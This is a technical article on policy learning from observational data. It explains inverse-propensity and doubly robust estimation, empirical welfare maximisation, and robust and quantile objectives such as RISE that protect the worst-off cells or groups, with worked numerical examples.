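# Decision Rules That Protect the Worst-Off: Robust and Quantile Objectives in Policy Learning

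## Learning a decision rule from data, and what the average hides

Policy learning, a branch of statistics and econometrics, uses records of past decisions to choose a rule for future ones, such as which patients should get a drug, which unemployed workers should get a training place, or which students should get financial aid. The rule assigns each person an action based on what an institution knows about them. Most research looks for the rule with the highest average outcome across the whole population, but that average can rise while a minority does badly. A smaller body of work therefore tries to improve the low end of the outcomes, measured by the worst case over some hidden characteristic, a low quantile, or the mean of the worst-off tenth or quarter. These methods borrow nearly all their techniques from the average-based ones, so this section starts with the average.

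### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

Suppose a person either gets a treatment or goes without it, and larger values of the outcome Y are better. Statisticians give each person two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result with the treatment, and Y(0), the result without it. Only one of the two can be observed, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on an individual, Y(1) − Y(0). The draft textbook *Causal Inference* (Wager, 2024) calls this the fundamental problem of the field. Average effects over many people can still be estimated.

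A decision rule, or policy, is a function d(X) that assigns an action to a person from the features X available when the decision is made: d(X) = 1 means treat, d(X) = 0 means do not. The value of the rule, V(d), is the average outcome the population would have if the institution applied the rule to everyone. The conditional average treatment effect, τ(x), is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people whose features equal x. With E for an average over the population, the two fit together like this:

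V(d) = E[Y(0)] + E[τ(X) · d(X)]

Only the last term depends on the rule, so an institution free to use any rule gets the highest value by treating exactly those people for whom τ(x) is above zero.

Few institutions are free to use any rule they like. In *Who should be treated* (working paper 2017, published in *Econometrica* in 2018), Kitagawa and Tetenov mention legal, ethical and political limits, budgets, and the wish for a simple eligibility score. In *Efficient Policy Learning* (2017), Athey and Wager add that emergency medical staff who must apply a rule in the field need something like a short decision tree. The mean-optimal rule is therefore the allowed rule with the highest value, and the regret of any other rule is how far its value falls short of that.

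### Estimating a rule's value from old decisions

Past records show how people fared under the decisions actually made. Using them to estimate how people would fare under a different rule requires two conditions. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among people with the same features X, who got the treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. The second is overlap, which means that every kind of person sometimes got each action, so the probability of treatment given the features, written e(x), stays away from 0 and 1.

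A lottery secures both overlap and the absence of confounders. In Wager's example, about 90,000 low-income adults in Oregon entered a 2008 draw for extra places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and the state let a random 35,000 or so of them apply. In ordinary records, either condition may fail. An analyst can look for gaps in overlap, but no test on the data can establish the absence of confounders, an assumption that Kitagawa and Tetenov describe as "non-testable and often controversial". If that assumption fails, all later results can be biased.

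Even if the conditions hold, the records are unbalanced because past decision-makers treated some kinds of people more often than others. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this. Say a hospital has 1,000 past patients, half of them severe cases and half mild, with health scored from 0 to 100. Doctors treated 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The treatment adds 10 points for everybody, raising the average from 30 to 40 for severe patients and from 70 to 80 for mild ones. But the treated patients average 48 and the untreated ones 62, so a raw comparison makes the treatment look harmful, because most of the treated patients were severe cases.

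We now weight each patient by one over the probability of the action that patient got. A treated mild patient had a 20% chance of treatment and counts five times, while a treated severe patient had an 80% chance and counts 1.25 times. The weighted average outcomes are 60 with treatment and 50 without, which is correct. To find the value of any rule, we keep the patients whose past action matches the one the rule would have chosen and average their outcomes with the same weights.

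The method gives a patient who had a 1% chance of treatment and got it a weight of 100, so one unusual result can swing the estimate. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that, in a finite sample, adding the same constant to everyone's outcome can also change which rule scores best, so a researcher could change the chosen rule by recoding the outcome. They remove this problem by first subtracting the sample mean from the outcomes.

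The doubly robust score adds a prediction to the weighting. The analyst fits one model for the treatment probability e(x) and another for m(x, a), the expected outcome of a person with features x under action a. Each past person i then gets a score, a noisy estimate of the gain from treatment for someone with those features. With Aᵢ equal to 1 if the person got the treatment and 0 if not,

Γᵢ = m(Xᵢ, 1) − m(Xᵢ, 0) + [(Aᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) / (e(Xᵢ)(1 − e(Xᵢ)))] × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Aᵢ))

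The first two terms are the outcome model's estimate of the gain. The rest is the model's error on the person's observed outcome, multiplied by 1/e(Xᵢ) if the person was treated and by −1/(1 − e(Xᵢ)) if not. If the outcome model is right, its errors average to zero even after weighting. If it is wrong but the probabilities are right, the weighted errors cancel its mistakes on average. Either model can therefore be wrong without biasing the average, as long as the other is right, which explains the name. Analysts usually fit the models on one part of the data and compute the scores on another (cross-fitting), so that no person's outcome is used to fit the models behind their own score.

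The practical benefit of double robustness is less settled than the theory. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), with 1,000 people and 40 repetitions, the doubly robust rule kept regret low when one model was wrong, while the method that relied on that model alone got worse. When every model was correct, the plain outcome model converged fastest. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) uses real data on hepatitis C treatment in patients who also have HIV. It reports that every version of the doubly robust scores implied that all patients who cleared the infection spontaneously would have done best on the treatment that is least effective on average, or on no treatment. This is almost certainly not true of all of them, and rules built directly from estimates of τ(x) did not imply it.

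### Empirical welfare maximisation

An analyst who can estimate the value of any rule can do so for every allowed rule and choose the one with the highest estimate. Kitagawa and Tetenov call this empirical welfare maximisation. The analyst only needs to rank the allowed rules roughly correctly, which is possible without estimating τ(x) accurately for every x.

The winner will have won partly through luck, and the question is how much value that costs. Kitagawa and Tetenov's argument takes about two lines. The chosen rule has an estimated value at least as high as the estimated value of the truly best rule, because otherwise it would not have won. So its true value can fall short only because the estimates are off, once for the chosen rule and once for the best one, and regret is at most twice the largest estimation error across all the allowed rules. An average over n people has an error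 that shrinks like 1/√n. The largest error over a whole collection of rules is bigger than the error for any single one, since every rule that sorts people differently is another chance for a lucky estimate. This is where complexity comes in, and the full bound is

regret ≤ C · (M/κ) · √(v/n)

on average over samples, where C is a fixed constant, M is the width of the range of outcomes and κ is the lowest probability with which any kind of person got either action. The complexity v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension: the largest number of people whom the allowed rules can split into treated and untreated in every possible way. For rules that treat anyone whose weighted sum of k features passes a threshold, v is k + 1. Four times as many people halve the bound. Going from two features to eleven, which takes v from 3 to 12, uses up that whole gain.

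No other method can guarantee a better rate. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that for any way of choosing a rule from data on n people (with n at least 16v), there is some population in which its regret is at least about 0.03 · M · √(v/n). In many other populations regret is smaller. Mistakes about τ(x) matter most for people whose τ(x) is near zero, where a small error flips the decision. If the allowed rules include the ideal one and few people are near zero, regret falls faster, at close to 1/n when there is a clear gap around zero. A larger v can also help, because a richer list of rules may contain a better best rule. The formula leaves this benefit out, since regret only compares a rule with others on the same list.

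All this assumes that the analyst knows the treatment probabilities, as in a trial. With ordinary records the analyst has to estimate them, and Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee then generally weakens to whatever rate that estimation allows. Athey and Wager's *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2021) recovered the √(v/n) rate by using doubly robust scores. Their rule maximises the average of (2d(Xᵢ) − 1)Γᵢ, which adds the score of each person the rule treats and subtracts the score of each person it leaves untreated. The errors of the two models are multiplied together, so both models can converge fairly slowly; errors that shrink faster than n^(−1/4) are enough. However, the guarantee holds only for large samples and not for any particular n.

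The maximisation is also equivalent to a weighted classification problem. The analyst labels each past person by the sign of Γᵢ, weights them by the absolute value of Γᵢ, and trains a classifier to predict the label from X. Standard software can do this, although the guarantee covers only exact solutions. Several of the methods that protect the worst-off use the same reformulation.

The rate is still standard, and a survey, *Producing Policy Recommendations* (July 2026), gives it up to constants and logarithmic terms. Researchers have recently questioned the assumption that the rule will be applied to the same population that supplied the data. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, notes that governments design welfare programmes in one set of counties and run them in others, and that a rule with small regret in the first set may do arbitrarily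 badly in the second.

### What the average hides

The mean objective does not depend on who gains. At features x, the unrestricted mean-optimal rule depends only on whether τ(x) is positive, and τ(x) is an average over people who share x but may differ in every other way. Let S be one of those differences, a sensitive attribute that affects outcomes but that the institution cannot use when it decides. People who share both X and S form a cell.

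Suppose the people with a given set of features fall into five equally common cells. The rows below give the cells' expected outcomes under each action, sorted from lowest to highest, so the first numbers in the two rows may belong to different cells.

| Action | Expected outcomes of the five cells | Mean | Quantile at level 0.25 | Infimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
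| Do not treat | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The average gain τ(x) is 1, so the mean-optimal rule treats all of them. Someone who cared about the lower end would not.

The quantile at level q is the smallest value such that at least a share q of people have outcomes at or below it. In the top row, 20% of cells are at 2 or below and 40% are at 5 or below, so the quantile at level 0.25 is 5. The comparison between the two actions depends on the level. At 0.5 they tie at 9, and at 0.8 treatment wins by 14 to 10.

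The infimum is the greatest number that no outcome falls below. For a finite list, it is the minimum. The two can differ when S is continuous, like a blood reading, because outcomes may approach a lower bound that no cell reaches. The tail average, which is the mean outcome of the worst-off share α of people, lies between the infimum and the overall average.

In the table, these quantities range over the expected outcomes of cells. Other methods take the quantile over the outcomes of all the individuals in a population. The results can differ, because a cell with a good average may contain people who do very badly.

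Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, describe how maximising an average might go wrong in practice. In their hypothetical example, a new diabetes drug greatly helps people at low risk and harms people at high risk. If most of the sample is low-risk, a rule that maximises average blood-sugar control may prescribe the drug to most people, including those at high risk. This happens only if the rule is restricted in how it can use risk, since an unrestricted rule would not give the drug to high-risk patients. In job training, a rule that maximises average income tends to pick high-school graduates with short spells of unemployment and pass over people with less schooling who might also have gained a lot.

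Kitagawa and Tetenov observe that the institution can choose any outcome it likes, so if Y is a concave function of wealth, under which an extra pound counts for more to a poor person than to a rich one, maximising the average already favours equality. For money, this may be the simplest fix. But enough small gains can still outweigh a severe loss, and someone must decide in advance how much an extra pound counts at each level of wealth.

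### What the analyst knows about the attribute

Attributes can be missing for different reasons. A law or an institution's own policy may bar the use of ethnicity, sex or income in the decision. People may decline to answer a question on a form. The information may also arrive too late. *RISE* (Tan, Seymour and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sepsis, where doctors have to act before the laboratory results come back. What an analyst can do depends on where the attribute is missing.

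S may be in the training data but unavailable at the moment of decision. This is the setting of Tan and colleagues, whose method picks the action with the best worst case over S. Deleting S from the training data is a mistake, even though the rule can never use it. In the hospital example, the difference between severe and mild cases might show up only in a reading that arrives hours after the decision. An analyst who keeps the reading can weight the patients properly and finds the gain of 10 points. One who drops it is back to 48 against 62, and ends up with a rule that withholds a treatment that helps everybody. Even someone who cares only about the mean should estimate outcomes given both X and S, then average over S among people with the same X.

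If nobody recorded S, that method can't be used, and if S also influenced who got the treatment, the no-confounders condition fails too. Some researchers instead protect every subgroup above a certain size, which requires no labels. Others predict S from the data they have. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples* (2026) splits the resulting regret into a part due to the prediction and a part due to learning the rule from a limited sample. The prediction part is at most the largest possible treatment effect times the largest share of people whom an allowed rule would treat differently if it used the predicted S instead of the true one. More data for learning the rule shrinks only the other part, so the regret from a poor proxy remains.

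When S is available throughout, the rule can use it as another feature and becomes d(X, S). If the rule is unrestricted, the conflict between cells disappears, because the mean-optimal rule gives each cell the action that is better for it, which is also the best possible result for the worst-off cell. In the table, knowing S would let the institution treat the cells that gain and leave the rest untreated. The conflict returns when a budget or a simplicity requirement ties several cells to one action, and it always remains among individuals within a cell.

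The law partly determines which of these positions an institution is in, and in the European Union it changed in July 2026. EU data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions but not age, sex or income. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 made an exception that let developers of high-risk AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and inserted a new Article 4a, which keeps the exception and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. The conditions are still strict. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and the holder may not pass the data on and must delete them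 once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that the processing stay strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The extension creates no duty to look for bias, which remains a duty of developers of high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new starting dates for high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 4a covers detecting and correcting bias, but its text does not settle whether "correction" includes training a rule on ethnicity or health data to protect the worst-off cell.

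## The worst case over an attribute missing at decision time

Tan and colleagues' 2022 method, RISE (Robust Individualized decision learning with SEnsitive variables), handles an attribute S that is in the training data but unavailable at decision time. Newer work on the same setting mostly changes RISE's objective.

### The objective

The mean-optimal rule takes two averages, over S among people who share X and then over X. RISE keeps the outer average and replaces the inner one:

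mean-optimal rule: maximise E_X [ E_{S|X} { E(Y | X, S, A = d(X)) } ]

RISE: maximise E_X [ G_{S|X} { E(Y | X, S, A = d(X)) } ]

E(Y | X, S, A = d(X)) is the expected outcome of one cell under the action the rule gives it. G reduces all the cells that share X to a single number. If S is discrete, G is the infimum, which is the lowest expected outcome among those cells. If S is continuous, like a blood reading, hardly any two people share a value, so a strict minimum would rest on almost no data. Tan and colleagues instead use a low quantile, at level 0.25 by default.

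If nothing restricts the rule, the institution can choose the action with the larger G separately at each value of X. A restricted rule, such as a short decision tree, may have to assign the same action to several values of X. The outer average then matters, because the rule may leave a cell very low at one value of X if it gains enough at the others.

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with one feature X, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an attribute S that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of X. The two actions are labeled −1 and 1, and the table gives the expected outcome for each cell.

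| Features | Action | S = 0 | S = 1 | Mean | Infimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X ≤ 0.5 | −1 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| X ≤ 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| X > 0.5 | −1 | 5 | 27 | 16 | 5 |
| X > 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

For X up to 0.5, the mean-optimal rule picks action 1, which gives people with S = 1 an expected outcome of 0. RISE picks action −1, which gives every S group at least 11. Above 0.5, the mean-optimal rule picks −1 and RISE picks 1. RISE has a lower value than the mean-optimal rule (13 versus 15.5), but it raises the worst case over S, averaged over X, from 2.5 to 12.

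With several attributes, the infimum runs over every combination of their values. In an application to sepsis, Tan and colleagues split patients by lactate (above or below 2 mmol/L) and by an organ-failure score (above or below 6), which makes four cells for each set of features. Because finer cells subdivide coarser ones, recording more attributes or dividing them more finely can lower an action's worst-case value but never raise it, and this may change the rule.

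### Why S has to stay in the training data

In the hospital example, dropping S from the training data made a helpful treatment look harmful. Tan and colleagues express the bias as an inequality:

E_X [ E_{S|X} { E(Y | X, S, A = d(X)) } ] ≠ E_X [ E(Y | X, A = d(X)) ]

The left side is the rule's true value. The right side is the value computed from the records without S, which weights each cell by how often past decision-makers chose the action in question for that cell.

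In the example above, a coin flip decided who got which action, so the two sides agree and dropping S does not bias the mean. If past decision-makers had instead given action 1 to 80% of people with S = 1 and 20% of people with S = 0, action 1 would appear to lose 5.4 points for X up to 0.5, when it really gains 3.

Statisticians call this runtime confounding, a term from 2020. It also arises when a clinic uses a model trained at a hospital but lacks the equipment to measure S. The problem also affects prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a person's outcome with a stated probability. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) warns that training without an important S can make that probability badly wrong.

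Averaging over S in its true proportions removes the bias but not the disparity. Outcomes of 30 and 0 have the same average as 15 and 15, so for X up to 0.5 a rule based on a correct estimate of the mean still chooses action 1, and people with S = 1 still get 0. A worst-cell rule also needs S, because without it there are no cells to compare. RISE also assumes that no unmeasured confounder remains once X and S are known.

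### From outcome models to a decision rule

The analyst first fits a separate outcome model for each action, using only the people who got that action, with X and S as inputs. Tan and colleagues use neural networks, but other regression methods would also work. For each person, the analyst then estimates g₁(xᵢ) and g₂(xᵢ), the low-end outcomes under actions 1 and −1. If S is discrete, each estimate is the lowest prediction across all possible values of S, with the person's other features held fixed. If S is continuous, the analyst runs a quantile regression of the predicted outcomes on X alone, fitting a chosen quantile instead of the mean.

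The RISE objective then equals the average of g₂ over everyone, plus 1/n times the sum of g₁ − g₂ over the people who get action 1. Only the second term depends on the rule. Each person should get action 1 if g₁ > g₂ and action −1 if g₁ < g₂, and the wrong action lowers the sum in that term by |g₁ − g₂|. So the analyst can train a classifier, as in the mean-optimal case, with the label sgn(g₁ − g₂) and the weight |g₁ − g₂|. The classifier takes only X as input, so the finished rule doesn't need S.

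In the example, people with X up to 0.5 have g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 11, which gives the label −1 and the weight 11. People with X above 0.5 have g₁ = 13 and g₂ = 5, which gives the label 1 and the weight 8. A flexible classifier labels both groups correctly. An institution that had to treat everyone alike would choose −1 for all, because the mistakes would then have weight 8 instead of 11. People with S = 0 and X above 0.5 would then stay at 5.

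Tan and colleagues prove that the classification problem matches the original objective, but their proof does not cover how quickly the estimated rule approaches the best one as data accumulate. Errors in the outcome models carry over directly into the labels, and the lowest of several noisy predictions tends to be too low.

The quantile version can also be biased. Its objective uses the quantile over S among everyone with the same X, but the algorithm runs the quantile regression separately on the people who got each action. If S influenced who got treated, the mix of S differs between these groups, and the bias that the outcome models removed comes back.

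Suppose that severity in the hospital example is a continuous reading. Severe patients, who average 40 with treatment and 30 without, make up 80% of the treated, so the 0.25 quantile among the treated is 40. They make up only 20% of the untreated, less than a quarter, so the quantile among the untreated is 70, the outcome of untreated mild patients. The algorithm compares 40 with 70 and withholds a treatment that helps everybody. The correct comparison uses the quantiles over all patients, which are 40 with treatment and 30 without.

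The analyst can fix this by running both quantile regressions on the full sample, since the outcome models can predict both outcomes for every patient. The problem probably doesn't affect Tan and colleagues' real-data results, because their job-training and HIV data come from randomised trials and their sepsis analysis uses the infimum. But anyone who applies the published algorithm to observational records with a continuous S should make this change.

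### Cells and whole groups

RISE protects the worst-off cell at each value of X. A politician or journalist asking whether a rule is fair to people with S = 1 would probably want the average outcome of everyone with S = 1 instead. Tan and colleagues do not report this average for their example, but it can be calculated from the table.

Under the mean-optimal rule, people with S = 0 get 30 in one half of the range of X and 5 in the other, for an average of 17.5. People with S = 1 get 0 and 27, for an average of 13.5. Under RISE, the protective rule, both groups average 13, so they are equal but both worse off on average than under the mean-optimal rule.

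This can happen because the worse-off group changes with X. For X up to 0.5, action 1 is terrible for people with S = 1, and above 0.5, action −1 is bad for people with S = 0. Under the mean-optimal rule, each group does badly on one side of X = 0.5 and very well on the other. RISE removes both the bad outcomes and the very good ones. If the same group were worse off at every value of X under both actions, the conflict would disappear, because an unrestricted RISE would give that group its better action at every X, and no rule without access to S could give it a higher average.

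Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, take the worst case over whole groups. They write V_s for the average outcome of everyone with S = s and look for the max-min rule, which makes the lowest V_s as high as possible. Among the four rules that give each half of the example a single action, the max-min rule is the mean-optimal rule, whose lowest V_s is 13.5. The lowest V_s is 13 under RISE, 8 under always choosing −1, and 6.5 under always choosing 1.

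Frauen and colleagues also allow rules that assign actions by lottery, and a lottery does better still. If three quarters of people with X up to 0.5, chosen by lottery, get action 1 and everyone else gets −1, both groups average about 15.1, which is more than 2 points better for each group than under RISE. However, the expected outcome for people with S = 1 and X up to 0.5 falls back to about 3.

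As with cells, the conflict disappears if the rule can use S freely. Frauen and colleagues prove that at least one rule with the highest average is then also a max-min rule.

Tan's (2022) thesis, *Causal Inference under Data Restrictions*, describes the aim of RISE as going from average fairness to "conditional fairness for individual subjects". That is a reasonable description of the direction, although a cell is still a smaller group.

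The right unit depends on whether good results elsewhere make up for a bad one. They don't for a sepsis patient, who faces the decision once and doesn't benefit when other people with high lactate but different vital signs do well. Nobody tracks the overall outcomes of people with high lactate as a group either, so cells are the natural unit in this case.

Whole groups make more sense as the unit when the attribute is permanent and the features change. Suppose X in the example were the local unemployment rate, drawn afresh each year, and an agency applied its rule annually. Over time each person would pass through both halves of the table. Someone with S = 0 would average 17.5 under the mean-optimal rule and 13 under RISE, and someone with S = 1 would average 13.5 and 13. The mean-optimal rule would leave everybody better off in the long run, provided they could get through the bad years.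 Whole groups are also the right unit for questions about groups, such as whether a training scheme narrows the earnings gap between men and women.

A one-off decision involving an attribute like ethnicity is the awkward case, because people can reasonably complain on behalf of either unit. An analyst should at least calculate both sets of numbers before choosing. In this example, they lead to opposite conclusions.

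### Who counts as vulnerable

Tan and colleagues report results for everyone and, separately, for "vulnerable" people. When S is discrete, they call people vulnerable if their value of S gives the lowest outcome, among people with the same X, under the action that RISE rejects. In the example, these are people with S = 1 and X up to 0.5, who would get 0 under action 1, and people with S = 0 and X above 0.5, who would get 5 under action −1. The average outcome for vulnerable people is 2.5 under the mean-optimal rule and 14 under RISE.

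This leaves out the other half of the population. Under RISE, the expected outcome falls from 30 to 11 for people with S = 0 and X up to 0.5, and from 27 to 13 for people with S = 1 and X above 0.5. This half loses 16.5 points on average, while the vulnerable gain 11.5. The first group's 11 is the lowest expected outcome of any cell under RISE, so the people worst off under the rule are not vulnerable by the definition.

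With an infimum, the comparison can't go against RISE either. Suppose RISE chooses action a over action b, and call the cell with the lowest value under b the vulnerable cell. Under a, this cell gets at least the infimum under a, which is higher than the infimum under b because RISE chose a. The infimum under b is what the vulnerable cell would have got under b, so the vulnerable always gain from a correctly estimated RISE rule, however much others lose. A high score among them is therefore a check on the estimation, but it isn't evidence that the protective rule was the better choice.

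The quantile version of RISE loses even that guarantee. Suppose a treatment gives a fifth of people 0 and the rest 10, while no treatment gives everyone 9. The quantile at level 0.25 is 10 with treatment and 9 without, so it treats everyone. Everyone counts as vulnerable, because everyone's outcome under the rejected action is at or below the quantile of 9, and treatment lowers their average from 9 to 8.

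A more neutral comparison takes the lowest cell under each rule, whichever cell that is, and gives 2.5 against 12. This still favours RISE, as it must, because RISE maximises this quantity. But the comparison leaves out the 14 that some cells get under the rule while others get 11 and 13.

RISE takes the quantile over S of each cell's expected outcome, so it ignores variation between people within a cell, and nobody counts as vulnerable through bad luck alone. Suppose one action gives everyone exactly 12, and another gives half of each cell 26 and the other half 0. The second action has an expected outcome of 13 in every cell, so RISE chooses it at any quantile level, and half the population gets nothing. In the sepsis application, where the outcome is survival, a cell with an 80% survival rate counts as 0.8 for both the patients who live and those who die.

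Tan and colleagues deliberately take the worst case over S. They contrast RISE with earlier methods that guard against a low tail of individual outcomes, and argue that RISE aims more directly at disparities due to S. They are right, and this is a good reason to use RISE when those disparities are the concern, but RISE does not protect against bad outcomes in general.

### Other objectives for the same setting

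Work from 2025 and 2026 has kept the missing attribute but tried other objectives. *Leave No One Undermined* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu 2025, revised April 2026) is the closest relative of RISE. Its objective is based on each cell's regret, meaning how far the cell falls short of what its own best action would have given it, whereas RISE's is based on how low the cell's outcome is. The rule minimises the average of the cells' regrets, each raised to a power α of at least 1. With α = 1 this is the ordinary mean-optimal rule. With α above 1, one large regret adds more to the average than several small ones with the same sum, so the rule spreads regret more evenly.

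The motivating case is a mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents in Germany. A trial found that it improved job prospects for those from families of low socio-economic status and worsened them for those from better-off families. An agency that can't use family background would mentor everyone, since the average effect is positive. Regret, measured on an index of labour-market prospects, is then 0 for the low-status group and 0.22 for the other, with a mean of 0.12. With α = 2, the best rule mentors 88% of adolescents, chosen by lottery. The regrets become 0.08 and 0.19, and the mean rises to 0.14. With α = 3, the best rule mentors 82%.

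For α = 2, the share of people with features x who should be treated has an exact formula. Writing τ(X, S) for the average gain from treatment within a cell,

d*(x) = E[ τ(X, S)² · 1{τ(X, S) ≥ 0} | X = x ] / E[ τ(X, S)² | X = x ]

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The numerator counts the squared gains of the cells that treatment helps, and the denominator counts the squared gains and losses of all cells. In the RISE example, action 1 brings a gain of 19 and a loss of 13 for X up to 0.5, so the share is 361 / (361 + 169), or 68%. Above 0.5 the gain is 10 and the loss 14, and the share is 34%.

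The squared objective is also smoother than the mean, so the estimated rule can approach the best one at a rate of 1/n in favourable cases. But a cell that does badly under both actions has little to gain or lose, so it hardly affects the rule, however low its outcomes are.

A lottery over actions may be hard to defend to the person who loses it. In such cases, Kitagawa and colleagues suggest reading the share as the strength of a recommendation. They also give a version of the rule without lotteries.

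*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with RISE, separates fairness in actions from fairness in outcomes. A rule is fair in actions if people with the same X have the same chance of each action whatever their S, and fair in outcomes if they have the same expected outcome whatever their S. In the paper's data from an entrepreneurship training programme, one demographic group had a nearly 20% lower probability of getting an internship than another, a gap that equal admission would not have corrected.

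A rule that ignores S is fair in actions. It can also be fair in outcomes only if the gaps between the cells under the two actions have opposite signs or one of them is zero, because a lottery over the actions produces a weighted average of the two gaps. The RISE example meets this condition, and giving action 1 to a sixteenth of people with X up to 0.5 and to eleven twelfths of people with X above 0.5 makes the two cells equal at every value of X.

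RISE would also choose this rule if it allowed lotteries, because the infimum is highest when the two cells have equal expected outcomes. The rule's average infimum is 13.2, compared with 12 for RISE, and its mean is slightly higher, at 13.2 compared with 13. These gains hold only in expectation, since a person with S = 1 and X up to 0.5 who draws action 1 still gets an outcome of 0.

If one cell is behind under both actions, no rule based on X alone can make the outcomes equal, so the institution has to compromise. Bian and colleagues look for rules under which neither kind of fairness can improve without worsening the other, and then look among those for one with a high value. RISE doesn't have this difficulty, since there is always an action that makes the lowest outcome among the cells as high as possible.

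The table compares the rules on the RISE example. The last row shows what the institution could do if it were free to use S.

| Rule | Chance of action 1 (X ≤ 0.5; X > 0.5) | Cells at X ≤ 0.5 (S = 0, S = 1) | Cells at X > 0.5 (S = 0, S = 1) | Group S = 0 | Group S = 1 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-optimal | 100%; 0% | 30, 0 | 5, 27 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| RISE | 0%; 100% | 11, 13 | 15, 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
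| Best lowest group (Frauen and colleagues) | 75%; 0% | 25.3, 3.3 | 5, 27 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Squared regret (Kitagawa and colleagues) | 68%; 34% | 23.9, 4.1 | 8.4, 22.3 | 16.2 | 13.2 | 14.7 |
| Equal outcomes at each X (Bian and colleagues) | 6%; 92% | 12.2, 12.2 | 14.2, 14.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Free use of S | depends on S | 30, 13 | 15, 27 | 22.5 | 20 | 21.3 |

Many fairness requirements concern only the actions. In *Learning Optimal Individualized Decision Rules with Conditional Demographic Parity*, Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) maximise the mean while requiring that the same share of each group is treated, either overall or among people with the same value of a "legitimate" feature such as a credit grade. They show that the best such rule shifts each group's treatment threshold by a fixed amount, so it needs S at decision time.

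In the RISE example, the condition doesn't help. At every value of X, people with S = 0 gain from action 1 and people with S = 1 lose from it, so the best rule that treats equal shares gives action 1 to everyone with X up to 0.5 and to nobody else. This is the mean-optimal rule, which treats exactly half of each group and leaves a cell at 0.

Cui and colleagues point out that the recorded outcomes may be biased, which affects every objective in the table. In their example, free medical care benefits anyone whose health measure is above 3, but a prejudiced physician's scores make the benefit look smaller for minority patients. A rule trained on these scores with access to S recommends care for minority patients only if their measure is above 4. If the groups are equally large, demographic parity gives a common threshold of 3.5. RISE also gives 3.5, because above that point the lowest recorded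 outcome with care exceeds the lowest without it. Under both rules, people in either group with a measure between 3 and 3.5 miss out on care that would have helped them.

### Paying for the missing attribute

The last row of the table suggests obtaining the missing attribute as another option. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (S. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) tests how much value an institution loses by deciding without it. The paper covers sequences of decisions, such as a treatment that doctors adjust at every visit, where an early mistake also changes the patient's later condition.

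Their estimates weight past cases by inverse propensity. For each decision, the weight is the probability that the new rule would take the recorded action given X, divided by the probability that the old decision-makers would take it given X and S. Only the denominator uses S, so the new rule never needs it. The weights for successive decisions multiply. Even if the old decision-makers always gave every action at least a 20% chance, five decisions in a row can produce a weight of 3,125, so long chains need a great deal of data.

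Kim and colleagues measure the loss by splitting the records in two. They use one half to learn a rule that uses S and a rule that doesn't, and the other half to estimate the difference in value between them. In the RISE example, the true difference is 21.25 − 15.5 = 5.75. The institution should obtain S if doing so costs less than the estimated gain. If it has a budget and several attributes to choose from, it can compare the combinations it can afford in the same way.

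The confidence interval for this difference requires each learned rule's regret, measured against the best rule of its kind, to shrink faster than 1/√n. That is plausible when few people have a treatment effect near zero and doubtful otherwise. The test also fails if the two learned rules turn out the same, which is likely when S makes no difference.

Kim and colleagues measure only the average, but in the example the lowest cells also gain. When the rule can use S freely, the infimum averaged over X is 14, higher than under any rule in the table that doesn't use S. So when a laboratory result arrives too late, a faster test may protect the worst-off better than a cautious rule. That option doesn't exist where the law bars use of the attribute.

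## A low quantile or the average of the lowest tail

RISE needs training data that includes S, and it does not account for differences between people in the same cell. Another family of objectives avoids both problems. These objectives depend only on the outcome each person would have under a rule, ranked from lowest to highest across the whole population. An analyst can compute them from the features X, the past actions and the outcomes, but they still rely on the no-confounders condition.

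Suppose an institution has to choose between two rules for ten people. Rule P would give them outcomes of 0, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 10. Rule Q would give them 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9.

| Criterion | P | Q | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.4 | 6.9 | P |
| Quantile at level 0.1 | 0 | 4 | Q |
| Quantile at level 0.2 | 6 | 5 | P |
| Average of the worst-off 20% | 3 | 4.5 | Q |
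| Average of the worst-off 50% | 5.6 | 5.6 | tie |

P is four points worse than Q at the lowest rank and one point better at the other nine. The quantile is the outcome at a single rank, so it favours P at every level above 0.1. If the person on 0 fell to −1,000, the quantile at level 0.2 would still be 6. The tail average depends on how low the lowest outcome is, and it favours Q for every share below one half.

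### The quantile-optimal rule

In *Quantile-Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2018), Wang, Zhou and colleagues define the quantile-optimal rule as the allowed rule that maximizes a chosen quantile of the population's outcomes. Choosing a low quantile, such as 0.25, favours people who do poorly. The median is useful because a few extreme outcomes, such as very long survival times, barely affect it.

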